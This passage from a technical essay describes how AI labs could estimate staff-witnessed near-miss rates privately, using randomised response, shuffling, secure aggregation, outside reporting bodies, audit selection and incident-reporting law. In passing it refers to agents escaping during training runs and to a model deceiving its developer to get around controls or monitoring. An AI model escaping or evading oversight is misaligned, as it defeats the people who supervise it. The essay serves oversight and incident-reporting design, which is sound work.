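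A lab could use a pair of harmless questions, one with the true answer "no" for everyone and one with the true answer "yes". It might ask whether the person attended a meeting on a day when the offices were closed, and whether they worked for the company during the quarter. A single question isn't enough, because refusal lowers the estimate for the "no" question and random picking raises it, so the two can hide each other. Both lower the estimate for the "yes" question. At ε = 1, if D₀ and D₁ are the differences between the estimated and true rates for the "no" and "yes" questions, and f and r are the shares of staff who always send "no" and who pick at random, then on average

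D₀ = −0.58f + 0.5r and D₁ = −1.58f − 0.5r.

Adding the equations removes r and gives f = −(D₀ + D₁)/2.16. With 1,000 staff, this estimates the share who always send "no" to within about 2 percentage points, and the share who pick at random to within about 5. The two questions barely reduce privacy. Everyone has the same true answer, so the records contain no information about near-misses unless a person's willingness to follow the rules depends on what they saw.

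Harmless questions reveal confusion much better than they reveal fear. An employee who would never send a false "yes" about a near-miss may willingly send one about a meeting. A more sensitive control would be an incident that the company has already investigated and where access logs show exactly who was present. But if 50 of the 1,000 staff were there, the true rate is 5% and the typical error is 3 points, so only widespread disobedience would show. Those 50 people also have less reason to hide something the company already knows.

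The extended crosswise model, which Meisters and colleagues used, provides another check. It gives two groups of respondents different harmless statements, for instance one that is true for 27% of people and one that is true for 73%. The two groups should produce the same estimate. If 10% of people always choose "same", perhaps because it sounds safer, the estimates will differ by about 22 points. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the collector would usually notice. The check can't detect random picking, which pulls both groups' estimates equally towards 50%.

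False answers are easier to prevent than to detect. Before the real question, staff could do a practice round on a harmless one, as Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend, and answer a couple of comprehension questions. The lab should also decide in advance what it will do if the controls fail. At ε = 1, a 5% refusal rate lowers the estimate by 2.8 points, which is most of the true rate at the invented lab. The lab could reasonably commit to withholding the near-miss rate if the controls suggest that more than 5% of staff refused, and to publishing the control results either way. Without such a commitment, it could cite refusals as a reason to reject a near-miss rate it disliked, but accept a flattering rate despite the same level of refusal.

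## Getting a more accurate count by trusting someone in part

At ε = 1, a purely local survey of the invented lab is typically off by 3 percentage points, while a collector who held everyone's true answers could publish a figure within about 0.14 points of the true one. Several designs fall between these two. Some rely on two organisations not colluding, and others on one organisation keeping a secret. The designs below are roughly in order of how much trust they need.

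### Shuffling

Shuffling keeps the randomiser and adds a separate party, the shuffler, between staff and the collector. Each phone randomises the answer, encrypts it so that only the collector can read it, and sends it to the shuffler. The shuffler knows who took part, but it removes names and network addresses, waits until everyone has answered, and mixes the messages before passing them on, so the collector can't tell who sent each answer. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) explains that this works only if the shuffler and the collector don't collude.

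Takagi and Liew (2026) point out in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* that when each person sends a single message, the shuffler only needs to hide identities, which makes the system fairly easy to build. In a single office, a ballot box would be enough. Staff would toss their coins, mark the recorded answer on identical cards and drop the cards in.

Shuffling doesn't change the estimate, because the collector needs only the number of "yes" answers. But it greatly strengthens the privacy guarantee, because some of the other staff send answers that look exactly like random draws from what any one person might have sent (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020, *Hiding Among the Clones*). With the two coins, about 500 people get tails on the first coin and then answer at random. The number of "yes" answers among them typically varies by about 11 from one survey to another,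 which makes one person's answer hard to detect.

The guarantee now covers the mixed pile of answers instead of one named record, and it holds even against someone who knows everyone else's true answer. It also uses a second number, δ (delta). For any set of possible results, the probability of a result in that set if a given person saw a near-miss is at most e^ε′ times the probability if they did not, plus δ, where ε′ is the privacy level after shuffling. The same holds with the two cases swapped. The δ term allows for rare piles that reveal a lot, such as one with no "yes" cards, which shows that everyone's recorded answer was "no". The figures below use a δ of one in a million.

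For n people who each randomise at a local level ε, Feldman and colleagues prove that

ε′ ≤ ln[1 + ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)) × (8√(e^ε ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε/n)],

provided that ε ≤ ln(n / (16 ln(2/δ))). With 1,000 staff, that condition limits ε to 1.46. The formula therefore covers the two coins but not ε = 2, where the estimate starts to become useful.

*Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2022) gives a tighter formula, which works up to ε = 2.03 for the same lab. Feldman and his colleagues later found an error in their general proof, but the result still holds for randomised response.

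For a yes/no question, the collector can skip both formulas and calculate the guarantee numerically. Suppose that nobody else saw a near-miss and that K recorded answers are "yes". By an exact identity in Shvets (2026), in *Fixed-Composition Shuffle Asymptotics in the Full-Support Gaussian Regime*, this total is

[K e^ε + (n − K)e^(−ε)] / n

times as likely if this person saw a near-miss as if they did not. With the two coins and a total of 270, the ratio is 1.05, so the odds that they saw one rise by 5%. A total of 200 or lower would occur only about once in 9,000 surveys, and even a total of exactly 200 would lower the odds by just 13%. Weighting every possible total by its probability gives the smallest ε′ that satisfies the definition:

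| Local ε | Standard error, 1,000 staff | ε′ by the 2020 formula | ε′ by the 2022 formula | ε′ calculated numerically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.35 points | Does not apply | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.74 points | Does not apply | Does not apply | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.44 points | Does not apply | Does not apply | 1.7 |

The numerical figures assume that everyone else's true answer is "no". A full guarantee has to hold for every mix of true answers, and *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) shows that the all-"no" case isn't always the worst. With a δ this small it should be close to the worst, but a lab should check the other mixes before it publishes a guarantee.

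A lab can use shuffling either to protect staff better or to get a more accurate count. If it keeps the local ε at 1, the error stays at 3 points, but the privacy losses from four quarterly surveys add up to about 0.5 instead of 4. If it raises the local ε to about 3.4, staff still have a guarantee of about ε′ = 1, and the error falls to 0.6 points.

A higher local ε also reduces the error caused by people who refuse to send a randomly assigned "yes". If a tenth of the staff who saw nothing refuse, the estimate falls by 0.5 percentage points at ε = 3, compared with 5.6 at ε = 1.

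If the shuffler and collector combine their records, staff have only the local guarantee. At ε = 3, a manager who obtained both sets could raise a 20% suspicion to 83%. With only the shuffled records, the manager could raise it to 33% at most, apart from the one-in-a-million allowance.

This trade-off is sharper for larger labs. To keep ε′ = 1, a lab needs only about 30 answers to be reversed by chance, however many people it surveys. The resulting error is about six people, or 0.1 percentage points for a company of 5,300. But that company's local ε would be about 5.1, which gives respondents almost no protection if the shuffler fails.

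Shvets proves that randomised response isn't always the most accurate single-message method in this setting, but that its disadvantage disappears as δ approaches zero. A more sophisticated randomiser is therefore unlikely to make the count much more accurate.

Team labels undo much of the benefit of shuffling, because each answer is then mixed only with others from the same team. For a team of 100, a local ε of 1 becomes about 0.48 after shuffling, compared with 0.13 without labels, and a local ε of 3 stays at 3. With a local ε of 3, if the other 99 people saw no near-misses, there is a 0.8% chance that all of their recorded answers are "no". The team's total would then reveal the remaining person's recorded answer.

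### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the phone doesn't need to randomise the answer. It splits the true answer into two numbers that are meaningless on their own and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. This is called secret sharing.

Suppose the servers do their arithmetic on a clock with 10,000 positions, so that 10,001 counts as 1. A person who saw a near-miss has the value 1. Their phone picks a random number, say 7,316, and sends it to server A. It then sends server B the number that brings the sum round to 1, which is 2,685. For three people, the servers might receive this:

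| | True value | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 7,316 | 2,685 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 4,052 | 5,948 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 915 | 9,086 |
| Total on the clock | 2 | 2,283 | 7,719 |

Each server receives only random numbers, since any share is equally likely whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The servers add up their own columns and reveal only the totals. The totals add up to 10,002, or 2 on the clock, which is the number of witnesses.

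An exact total can still expose someone's answer. A manager who knows 999 of the answers could work out the last one, and anyone who compares the totals before and after one person leaves could work out that person's answer. The servers therefore add the same noise that a trusted collector would, which gives the same error of 0.14 percentage points at ε = 1.

If one server adds all the noise, its operator can subtract the noise from the published result and recover the exact total. It is safer for each server to add its own full share before revealing its column total. The error then rises to 0.19 points, but the privacy guarantee holds even if one operator leaks its noise. The servers should also agree in advance on which groups they will count, because two totals for groups that differ by one person reveal more than either alone.

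A dishonest respondent could also split the number 500 instead of 1, and neither server would detect it. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh addressed this in 2017 with a system called Prio. Each phone attaches a proof that its hidden value is valid, and the servers check the proof together without learning the value. A campaigner can still enter a false "yes", but it adds only one witness to the count.

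Apple and Google used Prio during the COVID-19 pandemic to gather statistics from phones that warned people of possible exposure to the virus. The phones randomised their data before splitting it between the servers, so people kept some protection even if the servers colluded. Feldman and colleagues explain that the results on shuffling also apply to such a system, because a total reveals less than a shuffled set of reports.

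Since 2022, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has been developing an open standard based on this approach, called the Distributed Aggregation Protocol. The nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt web certificates built Divvi Up, a service for the protocol, and in 2023 Mozilla announced plans to use it for measurements in its Firefox browser. A lab would therefore not have to invent the cryptography, but it would still have to find two hosts that staff believe are independent. The lab's own security team and a contractor it pays would be a poor choice, since one executive could pressure both.

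If the two hosts collude, staff are worse off than under shuffling. Combining the shares reveals everyone's true answer, whereas a dishonest shuffler and collector would recover only randomised answers. The hosts can limit this risk by deleting the individual shares as soon as they have added them up. If a court ordered them to hand over their data a month later, they would have only two column totals. But anyone who had secretly copied both sets of shares during the survey could still recover every true answer.

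### Blocked garbling by an outside survey body

In the blocked version of hard garbling, a survey body collects true answers but records "yes" for exactly 200 people chosen at random in advance, whatever they answered. This reduces the error because the body knows how many "yes" answers were automatic.

Under ordinary hard garbling at 20%, the system decides separately for each person whether to switch a "no". Among the 960 people who saw nothing, it switches 192 on average, with a standard deviation of

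√(960 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 12.4 people.

The collector estimates the rate by subtracting 200 from the number of "yes" records and dividing the result by 800. The standard error is therefore 12.4/800, or 1.55 percentage points.

In the blocked version, the answers of the 800 people who are not on the list go into the file unchanged. The file then contains 200 automatic "yes" answers plus W real ones, where W is the number of witnesses among the 800. The estimate is W/800, and it is uncertain only because chance decides how many of the 40 witnesses were on the list. On average 8 were, which leaves W = 32, with a standard deviation of

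√(800 × 0.04 × 0.96 × 200/999) = 2.5 people.

Dividing by 800 gives a standard error of 0.31 points. In general, blocking multiplies the variance by almost exactly the true rate π, so at 4% the standard error is five times smaller. Boudreau and colleagues recommend blocking especially when few people have something to report, because the noise from ordinary garbling can then obscure the result.

Not everyone will answer. In the Bangladeshi trial, 63% of the workers took part, and nearly all the others were people the interviewers couldn't reach by phone. If the body chooses its 200 names from the staff list, it has to count how many of those people responded and use that number in the correction.

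The list also makes a leak more harmful. Anyone who obtains both the list and the named file can identify, on average, 32 of the 40 witnesses with certainty. The other eight stay hidden because their names were on the list. Ordinary garbling avoids this risk because the system can switch an answer immediately and keep no record of the switch.

Even without the list, any "yes" answers beyond the fixed number prove that someone reported a near-miss. The body could hide this in its published result by adding the same noise a trusted collector would add. At ε = 1, this raises the error only from 0.31 to 0.34 points. A leak of the file would still reveal that someone had reported a near-miss.

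Staff already have to trust this body with their true answers, so it could publish a noisy total, with an error of 0.14 points, and destroy the records. Blocked garbling makes more sense when the body must hand over a file of individual answers, perhaps so that others can study patterns across teams. It may also make sense if staff are more willing to speak when they know the file will contain false "yes" answers, as the results from Bangladesh suggest.

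### What aviation learned from trusting an outside body

Engineers can't learn what went wrong from any of these designs. That requires someone to hear an account of the near-miss, and aviation has given that job to an outsider for decades.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

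The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the reports were taken over by NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone.

The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. Each report has a tear-off strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter to clarify what happened. They then return the strip, keep no copy, and remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database. Reporters can use the strip to prove they filed, which is useful because the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

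The system collects detailed accounts, but like a lab's reporting channel, it can't measure how often incidents happen. So NASA also tried a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Interviewers phoned about 24,000 airline pilots between 2001 and 2004, as well as several thousand private pilots, and asked how often they had recently encountered hazards such as bird strikes and near-collisions.

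NASA stopped the interviews without publishing the full results. When the Associated Press asked for the data, the agency refused, partly because the findings might damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. News of the refusal in October 2007 led to a congressional hearing, and NASA released an edited version on 31 December. It had removed details that might identify pilots, which also made the data harder to analyse. In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council found weaknesses in the survey's design and some implausible answers, and advised against using the released data to estimate rates or trends.

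The NASA dispute shows that an outside body may have its own reasons to withhold a number, and that promises to respondents can conflict with demands for openness. It isn't evidence that trusted bodies leak, because NASA seems to have protected the pilots' identities throughout. A body that surveyed lab staff could avoid much of this conflict by announcing beforehand that it would publish one noisy total on a fixed date and destroy the individual answers. Anyone who later demanded the data would then get only the published total.

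An AI equivalent would need to cover near-misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a reporting system for adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. But the system would mainly monitor what AI does after release, so it might not cover an agent that escapes during a training run and is stopped in time.

Staff would also need written permission to speak to the outside body. The dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR shows that a conversation with an official evaluator can lead to a disagreement about confidentiality rules.

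### Visits to a verifier's premises

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI systems. Three of their six approaches rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They describe the first two as relatively simple and based on precedent, whereas most of the technical approaches need equipment that nobody has yet built or properly tested. They are less sure how well interviews would work, because people involved in a violation might be able to lie without being caught.

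That worry matters less for near-misses, which often have no culprit. Fear of the employer matters more, and the choice of interview location could reduce it. Staff could visit secure premises controlled by the verifier, leave phones and laptops outside, and speak in a room the employer can't monitor. They could give a full account as well as a "yes" or "no", and the interviewer could clear up confusion about what counts as a near-miss.

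As with the survey, the visits protect people only if everyone takes part, since a taxi receipt or a gap in a calendar could otherwise identify a witness. The verifier should therefore schedule everyone for the same length of time. At 20 minutes each, interviewing 1,000 staff takes about 333 hours, or 12 working days with four rooms running seven hours a day. This is feasible once a year, but doing it every quarter would be a heavy burden.

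Interviewing a random quarter of the staff would cut the work to three days. If everyone answered honestly, the estimated rate would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points from sampling alone, which is lower than that of the purely local survey of the whole lab at ε = 1 or ε = 2. The verifier would have an 82% chance of interviewing at least one witness to an event that six people saw, but only a 25% chance if one person saw it.

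Privacy then depends on the verifier. Its notes would contain true answers and detailed accounts, and the details of an account can reveal who gave it. The verifier could write up each event without names and destroy the original notes the same day. Like NASA, it would then have no record of who had reported what, but staff would have to trust that it had destroyed the notes.

### Comparing the designs

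If a lab only wants a count and can find two hosts that staff regard as independent, secure aggregation is probably the best choice. It is almost as accurate as a trusted collector, and neither host can read an answer without the other. Shuffling is better if one court or one owner might gain control of both parties, because the answers they could reconstruct would still be noisy. A lab that also wants to know what happened needs a separate channel for reports to a trusted body, and should keep those reports apart from the survey so that a leak of one doesn't help to decode the other.

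The table assumes 1,000 staff, a true rate of 4% and honest answers from everyone asked:

| Design | Who must be trusted | Standard error | What a subpoena or breach could expose | Can it collect accounts of events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely local, ε = 1 | Nobody who receives the answers | 3.0 points | Named but noisy answers | No |
| Shuffling, local ε = 3 | Shuffler and collector not to collude | 0.74 points | From the collector, unnamed noisy answers; from both, named answers with little noise | No |
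| Secure aggregation, total ε = 1 | Two hosts not to collude | 0.14 to 0.19 points | From one host, random numbers; from both before deletion, every true answer | No |
| Blocked garbling, 20% | The survey body and its interviewers | 0.31 points | From the file, noisy "yes" answers and reliable "no" answers; with the list, most witnesses | Not in the file |
| Trusted outside body, total ε = 1 | The outside body | 0.14 points | Any true answers, names and accounts it has kept | Yes |
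| Visits to a verifier, a random quarter of staff | The verifier and its premises | 1.1 points | Interview notes and any names it has kept | Yes |

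## Acting on the result without exposing those who reported

A lab can act on a survey estimate without revealing anything more about the people who answered. It can no longer do so once an inquiry also uses named reports or interviews, as most inquiries eventually must.

### Why acting on the estimate is safe

The estimate is safe to use because of post-processing: nothing a lab does with the randomised answers alone can weaken their privacy guarantee. Take any rule for deciding from the recorded answers whether to open a review, and hold everyone else's records fixed. For one person with true answer x,

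Pr[review, given x] = Σ Pr[recorded answer is y, given x] × Pr[review, given recorded answer y],

where the sum runs over the possible recorded answers y. The second factor doesn't depend on what the person saw. The first is at most e^ε times as large under x as under any other true answer, so the same limit applies to the whole sum. The argument also covers publishing the estimate or using it to choose which lab to inspect.

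A review usually reveals far less than the limit allows. Suppose the invented lab opens a review whenever the estimate reaches 8%. At ε = 1, one extra witness raises the chance of a review from about 8.8% to 9.4%. A manager who is 20% sure that someone was a witness should become only 21% sure when a review opens, compared with 40% after seeing that person's recorded "yes".

Reviewers would lose this advantage if they interviewed everyone with a recorded "yes". At ε = 2, they would call in about 150 people, of whom 35 were witnesses. The formal guarantee would still hold, but each invitation would reveal a record. A colleague who had thought it 20% likely that an invited employee was a witness would now think it 65% likely. It is better to choose interviewees by role or by the system they work on, without looking at the recorded answers.

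### Setting the threshold

A lab should fix its threshold before the survey, so that it can't explain away an unwelcome estimate afterwards. With 1,000 staff, the standard errors given earlier determine how often each threshold leads to a mistake. The table treats a true rate of 4% as ordinary and 10% as a bad quarter, assumes that everyone answers honestly, and uses a normal approximation:

| Review opens at | ε = 1: needless review at 4% | ε = 1: missed at 10% | ε = 2: needless review at 4% | ε = 2: missed at 10% |
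|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 25% | 9% | 6.9% | 0.15% |
| 7% | 16% | 16% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 8% | 9% | 25% | 0.15% | 6.9% |

With the 8% threshold at ε = 2, the lab would start a review about 0.15% of the time when the true rate is 4% and about 93% of the time when it is 10%. At ε = 1, the figures are about 9% and 75%, so over four quarters with a true rate of 4%, the lab would have about a one in three chance of at least one needless review. Averaging two quarters would cut false alarms to 3% and raise detection to 82%, but it would delay the decision by three months, and each person's privacy loss could reach 2.

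The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let π₀ be the ordinary rate, π₁ the bad rate, s the standard error and w the chance that a given quarter is bad. Let F be the cost of a needless review and M the cost of missing a bad quarter. For a threshold t, the expected cost of mistakes is

(1 − w) × F × Pr[estimate ≥ t, given π₀] + w × M × Pr[estimate < t, given π₁].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest threshold:

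t = (π₀ + π₁)/2 + s²/(π₁ − π₀) × ln[(1 − w)F / (wM)].

The first term is the midpoint, 7% here. The second term raises the threshold if needless reviews are the larger worry and lowers it if missed quarters are. The shift is larger when the estimate is noisier.

Suppose one quarter in ten is bad, and missing a bad quarter costs 20 times as much as a needless review, which costs F. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then 5.8% at ε = 1 and 6.8% at ε = 2. A lab that held a review every quarter, with no survey, would spend an average of 0.9F per quarter on needless reviews. With the survey, mistakes would cost an average of about 0.41F per quarter at ε = 1 and 0.03F at ε = 2, not counting the cost of the survey itself.

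The 8% threshold looks too high on these assumptions. At ε = 2, it would be the best choice only if missing a bad quarter were a third as bad as holding a needless review. It becomes more reasonable if bad quarters are much rarer than one in ten. We can only guess how bad each error is, but writing the guesses down at least shows what a proposed threshold implies.

False answers can defeat the rule. Suppose the true rate is 10%, but a tenth of those who saw nothing refuse to send a "yes" when the randomization calls for one. The estimate would then reach the 8% threshold only about 13% of the time at ε = 1 and 68% at ε = 2. A threshold with consequences also gives people a reason to cheat. The 25 campaigners described earlier, who could double the estimate from 4% to 8%, would create an even chance of an unwarranted review.

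### When an inquiry also uses named reports

Suppose the lab keeps the estimate secret and opens a review if it reaches 8% or if anyone files a named report. The true rate is 4%, and a manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has filed a named report. At ε = 2, the survey alone would trigger a review only about once in 680 quarters, so a review would make the manager 99% sure that someone had filed one. At ε = 1, false alarms are more common, so the manager's belief would rise only to 54%. If the lab publishes an estimate below 8% and still opens a review, the manager knows for certain that someone filed a named report.

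The post-processing argument doesn't apply here because the decision also depends on a report that nobody randomised. Interviews cause the same problem. If four of the five people on shift say they saw nothing and the fifth declines to answer, the manager learns a good deal from the interviews alone. The survey record can still multiply the odds by no more than e^ε, but no such limit applies to the interviews.

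A lab can reduce the risk of exposing reporters by holding reviews on a fixed schedule and examining any reports at the next one, so that the timing of a review doesn't reveal whether anyone filed a report. The scope of a review can still expose someone if the reviewers suddenly focus on one network filter. Some reports are also too urgent to wait for the next review.

### Hiding a report behind the choice of audit

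Richter and Kusner study the same problem for an outside auditor. Their auditor receives true reports about several targets, which could be companies or teams within one company, and picks one target to audit in each round. An audit resolves the reports about its target, and that target's count restarts from zero. The audited company sees every audit but never sees the reports. Their threat model still assumes that the company knows the auditor's method and every report except one, and tries to work out whether that one exists.

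Adding or removing one report changes the probability of any set of audit sequences by at most δ. This guarantee has no ε, so δ has to be far larger than the one in a million used for shuffling. At δ = 0.1, a company that initially thought it equally likely that a report had or hadn't been filed could guess correctly at most 55% of the time after seeing all the audits. If one person files k reports, adding or removing all of them changes the probability by at most kδ.

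An auditor who always picks the target with the most reports gives reporters no useful protection. With 50 targets and no reports, each target has a 2% chance of being audited, but a single report raises its target's chance to 100%.

The obvious remedy is randomised response at the selection step. With probability r, the auditor picks a target at random, and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this can never beat purely random auditing by more than δ. The first audit is enough to show why. With C targets and no reports, each has a chance of 1/C. One report raises its target's chance to r/C + (1 − r), an increase of (1 − r)(C − 1)/C. The guarantee requires this increase to be at most δ, so

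r ≥ 1 − δC/(C − 1).

When one target has more reports than any other, the auditor misses it with probability r(C − 1)/C, which is at least (C − 1)/C − δ. With 50 targets and δ = 0.1, random auditing misses it 98% of the time and randomised response misses it at least 88% of the time. The size of the lead doesn't matter, because the auditor ignores the reports equally often whether the target leads by one report or by a thousand.

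Their own mechanism adds noise to the counts instead of the choice. The auditor keeps a noisy running count of the reports about each target since its last audit, and audits the target with the highest noisy count. After an audit, that target's counter restarts with fresh noise. One extra report affects only one counter, and the choice of target depends only on the noisy counts, so the audits have the same privacy guarantee as the counters. The noise is correlated across successive counts so that it grows very slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and a target with a large enough lead in reports will therefore still have the highest noisy count.

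The simulations agree with the theory. Richter and Kusner first tested single audits with between 5 and 200 targets and leads of up to 128 reports. The counter method made fewer mistakes as the lead grew, while randomised response hardly improved. They then simulated 1,000 rounds with 50 targets at δ = 0.1 and measured how many fewer pending reports the audited target had than the most-reported one. On this measure, the counter method did almost as well as an auditor with no privacy constraint and much better than randomised response.

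The comparison slightly understates how well randomised response can perform, because the auditor in the long simulation chose at random about 99.99% of the time, and the theory allows a setting that uses the reports more often. The conclusion still holds, because even the best setting would be wrong at least 88% of the time.

A bigger difficulty is that AI labs may produce far fewer reports than the simulated auditor received, which was almost 11 per round. Suppose a regulator plans 12 quarterly audits among five labs at δ = 0.1. The noise in each count at the first audit then has a standard deviation of 5.4 reports, by Richter and Kusner's formulas. If one lab has five more reports than each of the others, the regulator picks it 47% of the time, compared with at most 30% under randomised response and 20% by chance. A single report raises a lab's chance of being picked from 20% to about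 25%, which protects the reporter but does little to direct the audit.

Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits, and their guarantee doesn't cover leaked access logs, narrow audits or what the company learns in other ways. A regulator that uses locally private survey estimates to choose which labs to audit doesn't need their method, because every answer already contains noise.

### What the law requires and a rate cannot supply

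A rate can justify a search through logs or a wider review of safeguards, but it cannot start a specific repair or meet a legal duty to report a particular incident:

| Rules | Deadline | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | The same four items |
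| The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | The dates, harm, victims, model, chain of events and response, followed by an analysis of the cause |

Both state laws also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

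Most near-misses fall outside the state laws. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York uses the same list. Three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's September event would count only if it met that description.

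California must publish anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028, but neither has to count near-misses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California requires companies to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not substantial dangers of catastrophe. A survey could therefore provide information that the state would not otherwise receive.

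The EU code comes closest to giving a near-miss rate an official use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a near miss much as the survey would. It also calls for companies' serious-incident reports to include any connected patterns from their monitoring, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". A survey estimate is aggregate data, but the code is voluntary and this monitoring covers models already on the market, so a near-miss during training might not qualify. The code also mentions anonymous surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but those surveys are about whether staff feel able to raise concerns, not what they have seen.

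Companies and officials don't always agree on which events the AI Act requires companies to report. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has had power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. It adds that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

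A staff member who answers "yes" in the survey hasn't reported anything in the legal sense, and the form should say so. A developer shouldn't use the survey as an excuse not to learn the details. New York's deadline can start once a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A near-miss rate alone probably doesn't provide those facts, but the review it triggers might.

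### Running a rate and a reporting channel together

The reporting channel should stay open all year and accept full accounts, while the survey asks everyone one question each quarter. Both should use the same definition of a near-miss, and the channel should record when each event happened so that the lab can match it to the right quarter. Every respondent should see the same link to the channel after finishing the survey, whatever they answered. If an account describes a specific gap, the lab should repair it at once, even if the near-miss rate is low.

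The lab can then compare the estimated number of witnesses with the number of people who filed reports. It should count people rather than reports, since one person may file several. Suppose the estimate is 40 witnesses and 12 people reported. At ε = 2, the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 66 witnesses, so the lab has some evidence that not everyone reported, but the share who did could be from 18% to nearly 90%. At ε = 1, the interval runs from 0 to about 100, and the gap could be noise.

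Even a real gap doesn't prove that staff are afraid. If 40 people watched the same agent escape and one reported it, the other 39 may have seen no need to report it again. The reporting form can ask roughly how many other people saw the event. If the 12 reports describe five events with about 35 witnesses in all, they account for most of the estimate. If they describe events that only 12 people saw, the lab should look for near-misses that never reached the reporting channel, and ask staff in general why people might not use it.

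The survey can also measure unreported near-misses directly, by offering three answers:

- I saw no near-miss.
- I saw one or more and, as far as I know, someone reported them all.
- I saw at least one that, as far as I know, nobody reported.

With k-ary randomised response at ε = 2, the share choosing the last answer has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the standard error of the overall near-miss rate rises from 1.35 to 1.9 points. This format avoids mistaking several witnesses to one reported event for a failure to report, but the last answer is the most awkward to give because it may mean admitting that one kept quiet.

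Having more reporters than estimated witnesses suggests a problem with the survey. Some staff may be refusing to send a randomly assigned "yes", or people may be using the reporting channel for events that don't meet the definition of a near-miss. A small gap may just be noise.

If reports double, as in the earlier example, comparing changes in reports and the survey rate over time could help show whether near-misses increased or people became more willing to report them. A flat survey rate would suggest more willingness, but this would be weak evidence at a lab of 1,000 people, because the survey would probably fail to detect a doubling from 3% to 6% even at ε = 2.
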